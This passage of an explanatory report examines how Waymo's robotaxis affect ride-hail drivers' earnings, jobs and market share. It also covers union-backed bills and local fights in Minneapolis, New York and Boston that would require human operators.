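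But quarterly earnings depend on how many hours people drive. If casual drivers left and full-time drivers stayed, average quarterly earnings would rise even if total work shrank. Part of the 16 percent also follows a national rise in gross hourly pay, which grew 7.3 percent, to $24.41, in the second of those two years.

Los Angeles looks worse for drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reported in October that drivers there had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data. The apps' share of the fare fell by only 3.3 percent there, compared with 46.3 percent in San Francisco. It fell by 28.7 percent in Atlanta, but a drivers' union there says Waymo is pushing pay down, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026).

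Gridwise warns that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. Waymo chose large, busy cities, where driver pay could have diverged from the national average for other reasons, such as an influx of new drivers or a change in how the apps calculate pay. Gridwise's sample also includes only drivers who use its app. A better study would compare drivers just inside and just outside a Waymo service area before and after the boundary moved. The expansion Waymo announced in October 2026 would be a good opportunity for such a study.

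### Whether Waymo's riders are new customers

YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) followed established Uber customers in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix. YipitData, a research company that analyzes emailed receipts, compared 268 people who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025 with 9,493 who never rode in a Waymo.

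| Average per person, first half of the year | Started using Waymo | Never used Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| All rides, 2025 | 22.8 | 12.9 |
| All rides, 2026 | 25.3 | 11.4 |
| Change in Uber rides | −13.8% | −13.2% |

Uber rides fell almost equally in both groups, so the people who took up Waymo didn't obviously abandon Uber for it. Taken at face value, this result suggests that most of their Waymo rides were additional.

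That conclusion is more favorable to Waymo than the evidence supports. People chose whether to try Waymo, and someone who has just sold a car or started going out more is likely to install another ride app. Without Waymo, they might have taken those extra rides with Uber, in which case Uber's drivers lost work without knowing it. The new users were also unusually heavy riders, and the sample was small, at 268 people. YipitData itself describes the results as associations.

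Whether robotaxis enlarge the market is also critical for Uber and Lyft, according to Morgan Stanley analysts cited in Sherwood News' *Where Morgan Stanley thinks autonomous taxis will be in 2032*. A fast-growing rival does less harm to the two companies if the market grows too, but the analysts expect both to lose significant market share.

### Waymo's share of rides

Half a million Waymo rides a week would be about 0.6 percent of American ride-hailing. This is based on a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by The Rideshare Guy, that a million rides a week would be 1.2 percent, which implies a national total of about 83 million. Waymo's share of revenue is similar. TD Securities' *Autonomous Vehicles* puts American ride-hail bookings at about $59 billion in 2025, and Waymo's estimated revenue of $350 million to $600 million is 0.6 to 1 percent of that.

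Drivers nationwide average $24.41 an hour and $15.78 a trip, which works out to about one and a half trips an hour. At that rate, half a million weekly rides would take about 320,000 hours of driving, equivalent to 8,000 full-time jobs. Most drivers work part-time, so the loss would affect more than 8,000 people. In Massachusetts, more than 70,000 drivers share roughly 1.75 million rides a week, or at most 25 each on average. At 25 rides each, 20,000 drivers would be needed to provide Waymo's half million, out of some 3.3 million drivers nationwide.

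The service is concentrated in a few cities, which those averages don't show. Robotaxis accounted for 15 percent of the value of ride bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 percent in Phoenix, according to YipitData estimates reported in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026). If Waymo's fares were above average, its share of trips was somewhat lower. In a USC Schaeffer Center survey, 5 percent of Los Angeles County respondents had used a robotaxi there in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used a ride-hail car with a driver.

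Banks expect the national share to grow more than tenfold by 2030.

| Bank | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Waymo has 7% of the US ride-share market |
| Goldman Sachs | Robotaxis have about 8%, with 35,000 vehicles |
| Wells Fargo | Waymo has 10%, with 465 million rides a year |

The Wells Fargo forecast in *Google's Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* implies 4.65 billion American rides in 2030. JPMorgan's 7 percent of that would be about 6.3 million Waymo rides a week, which would require 50,000 cars at the present 18 rides per car a day. By the same calculation, Goldman Sachs's 35,000 cars would each have to give about 29 rides a day, so its figures look inconsistent. The bank may expect busier cars, or it may be counting dollars instead of rides.

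These forecasts depend on how fast Waymo grows. Wells Fargo expected 18 million rides in 2025, but Waymo provided 15 million. JPMorgan's 7 percent figure is achievable if Waymo comes close to its fleet plan for 2027, but not if the fleet keeps growing by 140 cars a month.

Waymo could take 7 percent of American rides without reducing the total that human drivers give. Jefferies' figure implies about 4.3 billion rides a year now. If the total grew to 4.65 billion and Waymo took 7 percent, human drivers would still give about 4.3 billion. Drivers in Waymo's cities would bear the losses, and those elsewhere might not notice any change.

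TD Securities expects human drivers to remain the majority in a typical market for some years because demand varies so much during the day. Drivers would still have work, but the work would be worse if robotaxis took the steady daytime trips and left them only the peaks.

### The jobs Waymo creates

Waymo's co-chief executive argues that robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs, since people still have to change tires and calibrate sensors, according to AllMind's *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*. The service does need many kinds of workers.

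| Work | Where | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, charging, repairs | Depots in each city | Flexdrive, Moove and other contractors |
| Installing driving systems | Mesa, Arizona | Waymo and Magna |
| Building the cars | China, and Georgia for the Ioniq 5 | Geely and Hyundai |
| Mapping and supervised testing | New cities | Waymo and its partners, such as the taxi company Nihon Kotsu in Tokyo |
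| Remote assistance | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Waymo and its contractors |

*Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reported in August that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. A Bay Area depot worker interviewed in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) said that human feces wasn't the nastiest thing in the back seats. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) compares depot workers, who clean the cars, update their software and retrieve stranded ones, to the people who collect and recharge rental scooters.

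Reliable pay figures for depot work are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a driver who moves to a depot is better off. Even a known wage would be hard to compare with the $24.41 an hour that drivers gross, because drivers pay for their car, fuel and repairs out of that.

A Waymo that gives 18 rides a day does about 81 hours of a human driver's work a week, or two full-time jobs, and uses about four hours of remote assistance. In February, Waymo had 70 remote assistants on duty at a time, which amounts to roughly 300 full-time jobs, about half of them in the Philippines.

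To make up the difference, depot workers would have to spend 11 hours a day on each car. At $25 an hour that would cost $275, and Waymo would lose money on every car it ran. The service can save money only by using fewer hours of labor than human drivers would, or cheaper labor. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research suggesting that robotaxis redistribute work across different roles. They do, but the new roles almost certainly add up to much less work per ride. Waymo's service might still add jobs overall if most of its riders were new customers. The YipitData results are some evidence of this but don't establish it.

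### The Teamsters and bills for a person aboard

The Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck and delivery drivers, lead the opposition in most states. Their main demand is that every self-driving car and truck carry a human operator. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Government (*Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls*, 2026) that the union would try to block any bill without that requirement and without a right for local communities to set their own rules.

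By May 2026, labor groups had blocked proposals favorable to self-driving companies in at least eight states that year, Bloomberg Government reported. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* lists Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington as states where the Teamsters helped defeat bills. The union was also fighting a pilot program in Illinois, where Waymo had announced plans to map Chicago. Teamsters (2026) cited a January poll in which nearly two-thirds of Illinois voters opposed allowing any driverless cars or trucks on the roads.

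Proposals to require people take several forms:

- Massachusetts: a state bill to require human operators in driverless cars and trucks, which the Teamsters promoted in October 2025, according to Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025).
- California, delivery: a bill to require a human operator in self-driving delivery vehicles, as described by Ryan (2025), in *Calif. Driverless Car Bill Shows Path For Unions' Anti-AI Fight*.
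- California, remote work: a 2026 bill by state senator David Cortese under which remote staff would have to work in the United States and hold a California license, with a minimum number of staff for a given number of cars, according to a news story reposted by Awesome Capital (2026).
- Minneapolis: a city ordinance to put a "safety monitor" in every robotaxi and pay that person at least a minimum wage, as reported by Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*.

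Minneapolis came closest to adopting a rule. The council scheduled its final vote for October 1, 2026, and MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that the mayor might veto the measure. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, and on October 15 the council failed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).

Such a rule would effectively ban Waymo's business. A monitor earning $15 an hour for 16 hours would cost $240 a day per car, more than the $189 that a car might have left over even at San Francisco fares. The job would also be an odd one to protect, since the monitor would mostly sit and watch. Cortese's proposal would interfere less with the service. It would bring the overseas jobs to the United States, and it would create more of them if the required ratio were stricter than Waymo's one worker for every 43 cars.

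### New York

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt into driverless pilot programs, for a fee of $1 million per company. She dropped the plan in February 2026. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) attributes her decision to opposition from unions and safety advocates, who had found an unlikely ally in the Independent Drivers Guild, a group that Uber backs. Two legislators from the Bronx introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

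Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a person at the wheel has expired. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's failure there to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Waymo spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of 2026. An Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million over the same months on a campaign about insurance costs (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*).

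In September, A Better Road Forward, a group that Waymo funds and advises, began campaigning to legalize the cars. The group's board includes a former head of the state's motor vehicles department, who says he can talk to the unions because his 3,000 employees there all belonged to one.

### Boston

Boston has more ride-hail work to lose than most cities. More than 40 percent of the 91 million ride-hail trips in Massachusetts in 2024 started there, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). That is about 700,000 trips a week, more than Waymo's last published weekly total for the whole country.

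Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would keep robotaxis out until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs. Reason (2025) reported that an advisory committee with seats for the Teamsters, the App Drivers Union and two other labor organizations would then recommend whether to allow them. Even with a permit, each car would need a human safety operator. A Waymo spokesperson called this a ban "based entirely on vibes", according to The Daily Upside's *Boston wages war on Waymo*. In late October 2025, the councilor in charge said the proposal needed more work before a vote, Claims Journal (2025) reported.

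Waymo sent cars back to Boston in early 2026 and said it was laying the groundwork for a service there (Waymo, *Back to Boston*, 2026). That spring, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride-hailing after the App Drivers Union and other labor leaders objected (Wilkins, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, 2026, citing the Boston Globe). Drivers' unions were still rallying in October, when they testified against Waymo in neighboring Cambridge (Petersen, *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*, 2026).

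Protests have achieved less where drivers lack comparable bargaining power. Atlanta's drivers rallied in July 2026 and circulated a petition for regulation, according to 95.5 WSB's *Rideshare drivers rally against Waymo expansion in metro Atlanta* (2026), but Waymo announced further expansion that autumn.

### Arguments from riders and disability groups

Drivers' groups represent people who could lose income, but some passengers have had bad experiences with drivers. Jefferson quotes Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York, who argues that some drivers refuse to carry blind people with service dogs, whereas robotaxis will carry them, as the law requires. Ramsay (2026) reports in *Early Addition* that Christine Quinn, a former speaker of New York's City Council who sits on the board of the Waymo-funded group, argues that driverless cabs are safer for vulnerable women.

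The first argument is strong because a robotaxi has no driver who could refuse a dog on a whim. It is weaker for passengers with disabilities who need someone to fold a wheelchair or help them to the door. Quinn's argument is plausible for assaults and harassment by drivers, but measuring the benefit would require data on such incidents in both services.

The unions also raise safety concerns. Teamsters (2025) quotes a paramedic who fears that a robotaxi could freeze in front of an ambulance, which has happened in Austin. But Waymo's overall crash record is much better than that of human drivers. In July 2026, a Hunter College team led by former New York City traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, which have professional drivers. The team retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious flaws.

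The revised version of the retracted Waymo report found that Waymo had 62 percent fewer injury crashes and 87 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers in New York, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Schwartz is a prominent skeptic, so the result doesn't come from a researcher friendly to Waymo. However, the Waymo data comes from other cities, where the streets are different. The result still weakens the safety case for keeping a driver in the car, which leaves the unions with the argument about jobs.
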